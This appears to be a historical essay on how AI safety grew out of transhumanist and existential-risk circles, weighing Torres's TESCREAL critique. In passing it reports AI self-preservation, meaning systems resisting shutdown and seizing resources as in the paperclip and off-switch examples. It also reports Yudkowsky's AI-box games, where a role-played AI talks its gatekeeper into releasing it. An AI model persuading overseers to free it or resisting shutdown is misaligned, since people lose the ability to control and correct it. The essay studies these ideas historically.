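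The groups also overlapped in their affiliations and events. In May 2000, Yudkowsky announced a new design for a self-improving AI in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000). He signed the announcement as a member of the Extropy Institute and a senior associate of the Foresight Institute, and hoped to take a printed copy to Foresight. Bostrom first presented "Existential Risks" at a Foresight gathering.

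### The founding of the Singularity Institute

In September 1999, five months after starting his list, Yudkowsky asked the Extropians who had founded the Extropy and Foresight Institutes, where the early money came from and how the institutes had found volunteers (*History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky, 1999). He added that nobody should take his questions as a promise.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which he released in full on 1 January 2000, proposed an institute of his own. It would help to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but repeatedly redesigns itself, using each gain in intelligence to improve itself further, until it surpasses everyone. He wanted this done by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and that a superintelligence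 was needed before nanotechnological war became possible. He defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system. He thought the plan would probably have failed in part if humanity reached the Singularity only after a war that killed billions.

He also thought the easiest path to the Singularity required rich supporters in Silicon Valley, supercomputer companies that either believed in the project or turned a blind eye, and "no interference from politicians". If governments tried to regulate AI, he wrote, his side should fight the rules or evade them, and some laws might force the project to move to Australia or even China. The document is some of the best evidence for critics who say that the founders put their utopia ahead of everyone else's consent. Yudkowsky was twenty when he published it. That September he marked large parts as obsolete, explaining that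 the institute now existed and that his technical strategy had changed, but he did not take back what he had written about politics.

Histories disagree about when the institute began. Beard and Torres put it in 2005, the year Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a detailed chronology of the organisation under its present name, gives 27 July 2000 and lists the founders as Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins. The records from the time support the earlier date:

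- Yudkowsky added a note to his *Plan* that refers to "the creation of the Singularity Institute in July 2000".
- Brian Atkins signed a message to the Extropians as the institute's director on 3 September 2000.
- In *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), posted on 8 April 2001, Yudkowsky announced that the institute could now accept tax-deductible donations.
- The institute's own page, MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, lists tax returns from 2000 onwards, and ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* has filings from the 2001 financial year.

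The 2005 founding date is wrong, because the institute filed tax returns four years earlier. The mistake may come from its move from the Atlanta area to California in February 2005. Chronologies compiled later also need checking. Timelines dates the Singularitarian list to 11 March 1999, following an error in Yudkowsky's charter, which gives the launch date as Sunday 11 March, although that day was a Thursday. His covering message, sent on 5 April, gives the launch date as 11 April, which was a Sunday.

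The five-year difference matters to the critics' first claim because the institute opened two years before the 2002 paper in which Bostrom named the field. Had it opened in 2005, it could easily have been an offshoot of that field. Yudkowsky was already writing about how to make a superintelligence benevolent in 2001, so the earliest organised work on AI safety in the narrow sense did not begin as a branch of existential risk studies, at least if that field starts with Bostrom. The two seem instead to have developed alongside each other in the same small community. This correction weakens the first claim but, if anything, strengthens the case for a transhumanist origin, because it puts the first AI safety institute even closer to the Extropians.

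### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

At first the new institute intended to build superintelligence, not to warn anyone about it. In September 2000 Natasha Vita-More, a leading Extropian, asked whether it meant to research the coming Singularity and ways to deal with the growth of machine intelligence, or to "exercise a belief system". *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal* (Atkins, 2000) records Yudkowsky's answer: "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." He added that this was known to be significantly more promising than any other course of action, and that time was valuable.

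Yudkowsky already cared about human extinction when he wrote this, as his *Plan* shows, but he thought AI was the remedy. He reasoned that if moral truths exist, a superintelligence would probably discover them and act on them, and if they don't, nothing of value would be lost whatever it did. He therefore saw no reason to delay building one.

Years later, in *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he described the upbringing behind this confidence. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, Jerry Pournelle's reply to environmentalists who predicted that the Earth would soon run out of resources. He came to see history as a long fight between the scientists who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed steam engines and smallpox vaccination. When somebody said that technology has risks as well as benefits, he assumed they wanted either easy applause or a way to regulate the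 technology out of existence. In the comments, he recalled that he had noticed the danger of nanotechnology before that of engineered plagues, and had never thought nuclear weapons likely to cause total extinction. Recollections of youth are weak evidence by themselves, but these fit the *Plan*. They also suggest that his fear of extinction began with the technologies transhumanists favoured, and owed little to Einstein or Sagan.

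The first clear sign of a change was *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which separated the question of how to create a mind from the question of whether that mind would benefit the world. Yudkowsky argued that an AI's psychology might be very unlike a human's, and that how it differed would depend partly on its designers' choices. They would therefore have to build in benevolence, and he tried to describe an architecture that would do so. This is recognisably the alignment problem, though he still expected to solve it himself, and fairly soon. In spring 2001, the Singularity Institute announced that its staff were beginning to "evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects" and that their long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" (reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*).

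In 2002 Yudkowsky tested a popular proposal for containing a powerful AI, which was to keep it on a computer with no connection to the outside world. He played the AI in a text conversation with a volunteer, who had the power to release it but tried to refuse. He won against Nathan Russell in March, David McFadzean in July, and Carl Shulman in 2005. These games show that one person can sometimes persuade another to change their mind. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret, so outsiders can't tell how he won or whether a less sympathetic volunteer would have kept refusing.

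Yudkowsky dates his full change of mind to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalls realising then what the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would really have done. Timelines describes a longer process, between 2000 and 2003, in which he concluded that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. His writings from those years fit the gradual account better, since he was already treating benevolence as a design problem by mid-2001.

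Much of the discussion had by then moved to SL4, a mailing list that began in February 2000 and was named after "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale for ranking ideas by how startling they are. Its members discussed transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risk. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told them that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract some by writing a book about how to think rationally. That project presumably grew into the essays from which he started LessWrong in 2009. If so, the rationalist community began partly as a recruiting effort for a singularitarian institute, which is good evidence that at least rationalism and singularitarianism belong together in the acronym.

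The institute's public statements changed more slowly than its researcher did. *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), an April blog post, quotes the institute's website as saying it was "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". In *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson, 2004), a bulletin sent to SL4 in May, the director Tyler Emerson presented it as a community for "humane AI research". The institute sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference in 2004 and 2005. Through 2006, its tax forms gave its purpose as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and from 2007 they referred to developing "safe, stable" artificial general intelligence.

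So Yudkowsky had moved from speed to safety, but he still wanted a superintelligence and still wanted his own institute to build it. Torres is right about this part of the founders' motive. The charge that the safety work was insincere is harder to support, because Yudkowsky had to conclude that his own plan might have killed everyone, and he said so in public.

### Astronomical numbers

Yudkowsky lacked a formal theory of why extinction would be so much worse than other disasters, and Bostrom supplied one. Bostrom was also as openly transhumanist as Yudkowsky. In his 2003 paper "Transhumanist Values", which Beard and Torres quote, he wrote that the movement's core value was "having the opportunity to explore the transhuman and posthuman realms".

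The theory starts from the number of people who could live in the future. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity could support if it colonised the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own. He assumed the supercluster has about 10 trillion (10¹³) stars and, drawing on speculative designs for planet-sized computers, supposed that each star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second. Simulating a human brain takes roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated minds at any one time. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay in colonising the supercluster loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ per second.

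For readers who doubted that a computer could be a person, Bostrom gave a more cautious figure. If each star supported ten billion biological humans, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay would still mean losing more than ten trillion lives. Ćirković's estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives per century was far higher than either of Bostrom's, but Bostrom thought it relied on technology that nobody had outlined.

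Bostrom concluded from this that avoiding extinction matters more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a small fraction of the possible future, whereas extinction loses all of it. A utilitarian who considered only the losses from delay would favor haste, as Yudkowsky did in 1999.

A small reduction in existential risk can outweigh a long delay in colonising space. Suppose that settlers could fill the supercluster for a billion years, or ten million centuries. At the cautious estimate of 10²³ lives per century, that future contains 10³⁰ lives. A fast policy gives humanity an 80% chance of getting there on schedule, which is worth 8 × 10²⁹ expected lives. A careful policy raises the chance to 81% but starts colonisation a thousand years later. The extra percentage point adds 10²⁸ expected lives, while the delay subtracts less than 10²⁴. The gain is more than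 ten thousand times the loss, and the careful policy would remain better until the delay reached about twelve million years. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

Bostrom had already turned this priority into a rule for altruists in 2002. He called it "Maxipok", short for maximising the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome in which humanity avoids existential disaster. In "Astronomical Waste" he put it more bluntly, as "Minimize existential risk!"

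Torres stresses the last step, that the technologies needed to colonise galaxies were also among the greatest dangers on Bostrom's list. Beard and Torres give the example of gene editing, which might stop ageing but could also help someone make a new pathogen. They present existential risk studies as a search for safe ways to develop such technologies. This is the critics' best explanation of why transhumanists began to study the end of the world.

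In *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), the artist and scholar Dejan Grba criticises the same reasoning more sharply, arguing that Bostrom's definition puts a nuclear holocaust in the same category as a fair and sustainable society that never makes another major technological advance. The figures support his point. A permanent Earth-bound civilisation of ten billion people would realise about one ten-trillionth of even the cautious estimate, so in Bostrom's arithmetic it hardly differs from extinction, though most people would say the difference is enormous.

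But the argument doesn't depend on transhumanism. The cautious estimate involves only ordinary people living around other stars, with no enhanced humans or digital minds. Carl Sagan, the nuclear winter scientist, made a similar calculation for Earth alone and found that another ten million years of human survival could mean 500 trillion future people. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already called extinction the greatest conceivable crime from a utilitarian point of view. The argument does need the moral view that creating a happy person is good in the same way as helping an existing one, which many philosophers reject. Jan Narveson held that utilitarians should be "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

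Bostrom also considered the view that only people who exist now, or will exist anyway, count morally. On that view, extinction would take perhaps forty years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, which is terrible but comparable to the harm from poverty and disease. But if some of those people had a small chance of living for billions of years, provided the right technology arrived before they died, they would have a strong reason to want it soon. Bostrom accepted that they would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of catastrophe. This suggests that transhumanist hopes alone can favour developing technology quickly. Bostrom's near-absolute priority for safety came from utilitarianism. The critics usually present the two doctrines as one package, and Bostrom did combine them, but they can conflict.

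### The Future of Humanity Institute

In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute within Oxford's philosophy faculty, which gave the study of existential risk an academic respectability that no mailing list could. Anders Sandberg, who joined early on, had been a regular on the Extropians list and had chaired the Swedish transhumanist association. Yudkowsky never worked at the institute, but in the year it opened he was writing chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which became its best-known early book. In one of them, on AI, he argued to academic readers that a superintelligence would not be benevolent by default.

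The critics' second claim is therefore well supported for both institutes. Their founders were committed transhumanists who had belonged to the same mailing lists and published in each other's journals and books. But the Oxford institute covered a much wider range of subjects than Yudkowsky's, including pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, and many people who wrote for its collection, including Rees, had no connection with transhumanism.

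### Leslie, Rees and Joy

John Leslie's *The End of the World* appeared in 1996, six years before Bostrom's paper. Leslie, a Canadian philosopher best known for his work on why the universe exists, estimated a roughly 30% chance that humanity would die out within five centuries. He did not advocate a posthuman future. Beard and Torres count Leslie and Rees among the field's founders, and they find that Leslie examined the risks cause by cause, as Bostrom later did. Rees belonged to the older tradition of scientists' warnings, though he too wrote about the immense future that humanity could lose.

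These two show that a person could come to consider the whole class of dangers in another way, though critics can still reply that neither of them founded an institute in those years or gave the field its central concept. If Bostrom had never written his paper, someone might well have built a field on Leslie's book, and its researchers would probably have been less interested in superintelligence and not at all interested in maxipok.

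Some of the warnings about AI came from established researchers in the field. A news item that the Foresight Institute reprinted around 2001 reported that Minsky agreed robots might soon drive humans extinct and called for considered debate. Minsky moved in the same circles as the Extropians, so he was only partly an outsider. The same page describes a talk about merging with machines that the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave at a Foresight conference. A graduate student in the audience called it "the most hideous message that has been proposed in human history", and much of the room giggled.

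Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the message more seriously. He traced his alarm to a conversation with Kurzweil in 1998. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000), he accepted much of what the transhumanists predicted about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, but concluded that humanity should give up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Instead of a technological utopia, he proposed a society founded on altruism, in which states felt more responsible for one another.

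Joy's essay is the clearest evidence that the dangers can be separated from the utopia, since he took the transhumanists' warnings seriously while rejecting the future they wanted. By Bostrom's definition, Joy's remedy would itself count as an existential disaster if it were permanent, because it would stop humanity from becoming posthuman. Bostrom preferred to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that could protect against them, a policy he called differential technological development. He also doubted that a worldwide ban could hold, an objection that someone with no interest in posthumans might raise.

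In Torres's account, the founders turned to studying the dangers when they rejected Joy's moratoria. This timeline does not fit Yudkowsky, who had published his plan to resist or evade AI regulation three months before Joy's essay appeared. He began to worry about AI the following year because he had started to doubt that a superintelligence would be good of its own accord.

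## How existential risk institutes built a field called AI safety

AI safety developed within existential risk studies, Bostrom's field, though it did not begin as a branch of it. From 2006 onwards, people at a handful of existential risk institutes wrote the texts that newcomers read and organised the meeting that brought in leading computer scientists. Donors close to them paid for much of the research. In their own histories, insiders agree with Torres about most of this.

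### Yudkowsky's chapter on AI

In an online message announcing his two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky called the one on AI "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI", his term for AI that is reliably benevolent. He asked people who had linked to his 2001 treatise, *Creating Friendly AI*, to link to the chapter instead. Readers who followed those links to learn about his institute's work would then start with a chapter from a book about global disasters. Oxford University Press published the chapter as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008).

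Yudkowsky (2006) wrote in his draft that the greatest danger of AI is "that people conclude too early that they understand it". He argued that people predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works only because human brains are nearly alike. Old science fiction magazines showed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, although a giant insect would presumably be attracted to its own species. Human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, and two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

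Nobody can assume that an intelligent machine will be kind. Engineers can promise that a bridge will carry 30 tons because they choose a design they understand. They don't need to predict how every possible heap of steel would behave. Yudkowsky feared that AI researchers would instead combine algorithms that worked, without understanding how they worked together, and then trust the result. Designers might give the machine the wrong aim, or they might choose a good aim and build a machine that pursued something else. Either mistake could be fatal, because intelligence is more powerful than people tend to think. They think of the gap between a village idiot and Einstein, which is tiny compared with the gap between an amoeba and a human. People who say that intelligence is no match for a gun forget that guns are a product of intelligence.

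None of these steps depends on posthumans or on colonising the galaxy, so a reader who wanted humanity to stay exactly as it is could accept them all. The critics' better evidence is how few people were involved. Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were "no existing major works to cite", and he thanked Bostrom, Ćirković and Hanson, among others, for their comments. He had missed at least one book, *Catastrophe* (2004), in which the American judge Richard Posner discussed the danger at some length. In 2013 Yudkowsky's institute wrote that Posner seemed to be independent of "the Bostrom-Yudkowsky tradition that dominates the topic today". That remark appears in *Timeline of AI safety*, a chronology compiled by people sympathetic to the field. It describes 2000 to 2012 as a time of "close connections with transhumanism", which fits Torres's view, and 2013 to 2022 as a period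 of "separation from transhumanism", which Torres would dispute.

The Singularity Institute was also moving away from its aim of bringing about the Singularity. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that the institute wanted to "reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion", which is another name for the Singularity. The institute sold the "Singularity" brand and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

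### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) took these ideas to readers who had never seen a transhumanist mailing list. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field from a textbook on existential risk studies, boil the case up to and including the book down to three steps:

1. AI will improve in a sudden jump, producing a single system with general abilities and goals of its own that can dominate the rest of the world.
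2. Almost any goal such a system might have would lead to an existential catastrophe.
3. So unless its designers are very careful, building it will cause one.

Bostrom supported the second step, which sounds extravagant, with two general claims. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so greater intelligence does not in itself make a system kinder. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals call for similar means, because a system will usually do better at any task if it stays switched on, keeps its goal and acquires more resources.

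Bostrom's best-known example, which he first used in 2003, is a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and stops anyone from interfering, since interference would mean fewer paperclips. Asking for only a million paperclips doesn't help much. The system can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to turn the planet into a machine for recounting them. An off switch causes trouble too, as Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI showed in 2015. A system that places too little value on being switched off will resist, and one that places too much value on it will provoke people into pressing the button. If its designers try to make it value shutting down and staying on exactly equally, it will gamble, and force a shutdown whenever the gamble goes badly.

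Later researchers questioned most of the argument. Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, pointed out that a sudden jump is unlikely because a new technology usually follows a slightly worse version. Drexler, the nanotechnology pioneer, proposed that advanced AI might consist of many services that each do a bounded task, with no single agent in charge. Ben Garfinkel objected that the range of possible designs is little evidence of which design people will choose. For example, most ways of arranging the windows on an aeroplane leave at least one open, but this doesn't endanger passengers because manufacturers have excellent reasons to close them all.

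Burden et al. think a weaker form of the argument survived, since gradual progress could also end badly, and they cite a 2021 estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. Much of this criticism came from inside the field. Drexler, for instance, wrote his alternative as a report for Bostrom's institute. The field's members were evidently not just repeating its founders. But people who already took the danger seriously did most of the testing of these arguments, and they may have been less critical of the assumptions they shared.

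Pueyo (2018), an ecologist in Barcelona, noticed one such assumption from outside the field. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* traces the division of superintelligences into friendly and hostile ones to Yudkowsky's work of 2001. Pueyo took the danger seriously but complained that researchers treated it as a technical problem when it was also a political one. In his thought experiment, engineers have already solved the technical part. Companies that keep more of their earnings grow faster, so competition favours those that cut wages, then cut dividends, and finally replace their human managers with machines. The machines do what the market rewards, and the results are terrible for nearly everyone, possibly including the rich. This seems a more useful point about the field's origins than a list of personal connections. People who had hoped that a superintelligence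 would solve humanity's problems naturally focused on how to build it correctly and were slower to ask who would own it.

### From Cambridge to Puerto Rico

In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype, announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. (*Timeline of AI safety* dates its launch to July 2013.) Tallinn had come to the subject by reading Yudkowsky, and he and the investor Peter Thiel were the main donors to the early field. In spring 2014 Tallinn also helped the physicist Max Tegmark and others found the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts, so he connects both new institutes to Yudkowsky's.

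Rees fits the critics' account less well. Another founder of the Cambridge centre had learned about AI from Yudkowsky, but Rees had placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" in *Our Final Century*. He also compared belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take the faithful up to heaven.

The Future of Life Institute won broader support among AI researchers than the older organisations had. From 2 to 5 January 2015 it brought AI researchers together with people from the existential risk institutes at a conference in Puerto Rico. Soares later called this the "turning point" at which top academics began to pay attention to the risk. An open letter that month called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", a goal few computer scientists could object to. Its signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon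 Musk, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. The 2009 edition of that book had already mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky.

Musk, who had called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" the previous October, gave the institute $10 million for research grants. It announced the first recipients on 1 July. In August, Musk sat on a panel about AI risk at the effective altruists' main conference with Bostrom, Russell, Soares and Daniel Dewey, who was about to start distributing far more grant money.

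### Money and recruits

Dewey joined Open Philanthropy that year and became its officer for risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy was a funder close to effective altruism, and its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The largest of its early AI grants in *Timeline of AI safety* are these:

| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Future of Life Institute, to add to Musk's grants | $1.2 million |
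| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley (led by Russell) | $5.6 million |
| August 2016 and October 2017 | MIRI | $4.25 million |
| March 2017 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | $2 million |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million |
| May 2017 | UCLA School of Law | $1.5 million |
| July 2017 | Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2.4 million |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | $55 million over five years |

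Including the smaller grants, the awards listed through 2017 total about $48 million. OpenAI received more than three-fifths of that. The two institutes that transhumanists had founded, MIRI and the one at Oxford, received about 13% between them, much less than the universities new to the subject. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI its larger grant partly because an "outstanding" machine learning researcher had praised one of its papers. Open Philanthropy also felt it no longer risked seeming to endorse MIRI's approach too strongly, because it had funded so many others.

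Other donors mattered too. Tallinn gave about $5 million through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in December 2017. In 2021, when the price of the cryptocurrency he held had soared, he gave $15 to $20 million, mostly for AI safety. In 2022 the founders of the crypto exchange FTX, who were effective altruists, set up a large fund, which disappeared when FTX collapsed that November.

The field recruited people through the same channels. The Singularity Institute (SIAI) had reported in 2009 that LessWrong was "a key venue for SIAI recruitment". 80,000 Hours, a career advice service for effective altruists, published a profile of AI risk in 2016, a longer article on working in AI safety in April 2017 and a guide to careers in AI policy two months later. In 2018 it suggested that some readers become specialists on China, partly because of AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI, moved to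 Open Philanthropy, which funded MIRI.

This funding is the best evidence that AI safety grew out of existential risk studies, but it doesn't show that the recipients shared their donors' hopes for the far future. Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal was famous for its work on neural networks long before the grant. A law professor in Los Angeles could use the money to study AI policy without ever thinking about the far future. But donors could make some questions much easier to work on than others.

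### What the words meant

Nobody has settled who first used the phrase "AI safety". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist in Kentucky, often gets credit for it because of a 2011 paper that proposed "AI safety engineering" as an alternative to teaching machines ethics. The phrase became common a few years later, for reasons that support the critics' claim.

David Krueger, an AI researcher who describes himself as a long-time member of the existential safety community, writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that the community adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an effort to "legitimize" the community's concern with extinction by combining it with ordinary problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing, and he gives the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as an example. By his account, the effort partly worked, but so many people with no interest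 in extinction began to call themselves safety researchers that some of the original group promoted a new term, "existential safety", to distinguish themselves again.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) argued that the AI systems of the time could injure people but not wipe out humanity, and that a technique that worked on them might fail on stronger systems and create false confidence. Critch and Krueger also wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. By 2020, then, technical researchers in the field were mostly justifying their work by smaller and nearer problems. Critch and Krueger gave a more ordinary explanation for this than concealment, which was that most of the work was relevant to both kinds of problem and researchers preferred to write about the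 concrete ones.

"Alignment" has a narrower history. In November 2014 Russell called for AI "provably aligned with human values", and that year Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI wrote an agenda called "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". Russell and MIRI therefore brought the word into use at about the same time, and MIRI used it in place of "Friendly AI". In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger says people invented the term for the hard technical problem of existential safety, which is how to make an AI system that a person can safely trust with decisions. At the time, most AI researchers thought it silly to talk about a program's goals.

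GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, changed their minds. It had learned only to predict the next piece of text, so it did not follow instructions. Someone who wanted the French for "apple" had to type a list of fruits with their translations and let the model continue it. The model could translate, but researchers needed a way to make it do such tasks on request. The methods they developed helped turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT, and "alignment" came to mean, more or less, getting a language model to do what its user wants. Krueger objects that this blurs a useful distinction between being misaligned and being misinformed, since an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges may be perfectly aligned but not know what the person prefers.

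The change also affected which label researchers identify with. Krueger recently heard a researcher say, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. BlueDot Impact's *What is AI alignment*, an introduction for newcomers, still warns readers that many researchers don't use "AI safety" in its intuitive sense of preventing accidents.

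The critics are right that the words came largely from people worried about extinction. Torres also ties "alignment" to a posthuman utopia, but nothing in this history supports that link.

### Where the AI companies came from

In June 2023 Torres wrote in Truthdig that the seven ideologies were "a central reason" why companies like OpenAI and DeepMind were trying to build AGI. By November 2026 Torres was making a stronger claim, that every major company in the race to superintelligence "directly emerged" out of the movement, and that their founders wanted utopia and profit became important only after ChatGPT. In an encyclopedia entry, Torres names DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three are connected to the movement, some more strongly than others.

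Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had the clearest ties to the movement. He had won a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars from the Singularity Institute, and in 2011 he told a LessWrong interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century. Thiel, whom the founders met through the institute's annual conference, was an early investor, and so was Tallinn. Torres counts Hassabis as a TESCREAList too, and quotes his view that whoever solves intelligence can then solve everything else. But Hassabis was a neuroscientist who had once designed computer games, and he could have reached that ambition without the Extropians. Suleyman had previously run a helpline and advised on public policy. Without the movement, DeepMind might well not have found its first investors. The connection is strong, but "directly emerged" overstates it for Hassabis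 and Suleyman.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit co-chaired by Altman and Musk, who together with others pledged $1 billion. It said it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In February 2015, Altman had written that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a May 2015 email to Musk, which later came out in court, he argued that if someone was going to build it anyway, it should be someone other than Google. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI" and with being "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

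Altman was partly teasing when he wrote that in 2023, since he was telling a man who wanted to stop AGI that no one had done more to speed it up. The remark is still notable evidence, and it fits what Altman and Musk were saying in 2015. Other founders fit this account less well. Ilya Sutskever was already a leading neural network researcher at Google, and Greg Brockman came from the payments company Stripe. In 2017, a grant from Open Philanthropy brought in effective altruist money and put Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, on OpenAI's board.

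Anthropic fits the claim most closely. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded it in 2021 because they thought OpenAI was not careful enough. Tallinn led its first large investment round, of $124 million, and the team behind FTX led the second, in 2022. Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, joined the company in 2025. Torres told Religion News Service that "it's essentially an EA company", referring to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei has told *Wired* that she doesn't identify with the term. Whatever its founders call themselves, the company clearly came out of the field, because safety researchers started it over a dispute about safety, largely with money from the field's donors.

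The claim fits Google and Meta less well than it fits these three. Google started its own AI group, Google Brain, in 2011, a year after DeepMind was founded and three years before Google bought it. Andrew Ng, one of Google Brain's founders, later compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The claim fits Meta even less well. Meta opened its AI laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who has spent years ridiculing predictions of extinction, and in 2017 Mark Zuckerberg called the spreading of "doomsday scenarios" "pretty irresponsible". Zuckerberg announced a superintelligence laboratory in 2025, when several competitors were already well ahead.

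The Chinese developers have their own histories. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, and has given curiosity as his reason for pursuing AGI. Alibaba sold goods online long before it trained language models. Torres could answer that these companies joined a race that others had started, which is probably true. The evidence supports the claim that people and money from the movement helped to found the three companies that started the race, but that is much narrower than a claim about "every major AI company".

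Torres's evidence about what executives believe today doesn't show that they got those beliefs from the TESCREAL movement. Altman said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that he had been waiting for this his whole life. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that Musk has been saying much the same since January. Axios also reported that Jeff Dean, a founder of Google Brain, was leaving Google to start a company that aims eventually to automate machine learning research. Dean made his name designing Google's computing systems, not on the Extropians' mailing list, yet his project resembles the self-improving "seed AI" that Yudkowsky wanted to build in 2000. People can evidently arrive at this goal from ordinary computer engineering, once the machines are good enough to make it look practical. For these companies,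 the philosopher Seth Lazar is right that the TESCREAL account "ignores many other strands in the history of AI", as he told Religion News Service.

### Governments take over the name

In 2023 the field's central concern reached heads of government. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most eminent researchers on neural networks. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament that September. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes.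 Bareis, Ackerl and Heil point out in *AI going rogue?* (2026) that Bengio became chair of one of the groups drafting the European Commission's code of practice for AI in 2024.

These bodies took the field's name and some of its people, but they answered to ministers, who had other concerns as well. A government can now test whether a model helps people make weapons or break into computers without holding any opinion about humanity's long-term potential. Krueger, a founding research director at the British institute, recalls that his fellow director, Yarin Gal, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher. Krueger also thinks the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry have tied "AI safety" to "wokeness" to dismiss it, and that this led to some rebranding as "AI security". Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February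 2025, and a few months later the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from hiring or raising money in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024, less than six months after the Bletchley meeting. Its AI governance programme, which Bostrom and the political scientist Allan Dafoe had started in 2017, had already left the university and continued as an independent organisation.

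## The case that AI safety has several origins

There is a good case that existential risk studies was only one source of AI safety. The institutes that built the field took many of its concerns and most of its tools from earlier work. People had warned about losing control of machines since 1863, engineers had spent decades studying why complicated systems fail, and a few computer scientists were trying to make software agents safe before the Singularity Institute existed.

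### Warnings from Butler to Good

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a young sheep farmer who later became a novelist, published a letter in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name "Cellarius". He had been reading Charles Darwin. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, described machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever, in which usefulness to people replaced natural selection. Butler thought that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", and that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. The machines would probably be kind, he thought, since they would need people to feed, repair and breed them. He still demanded that people destroy every machine at once, and said that if they found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

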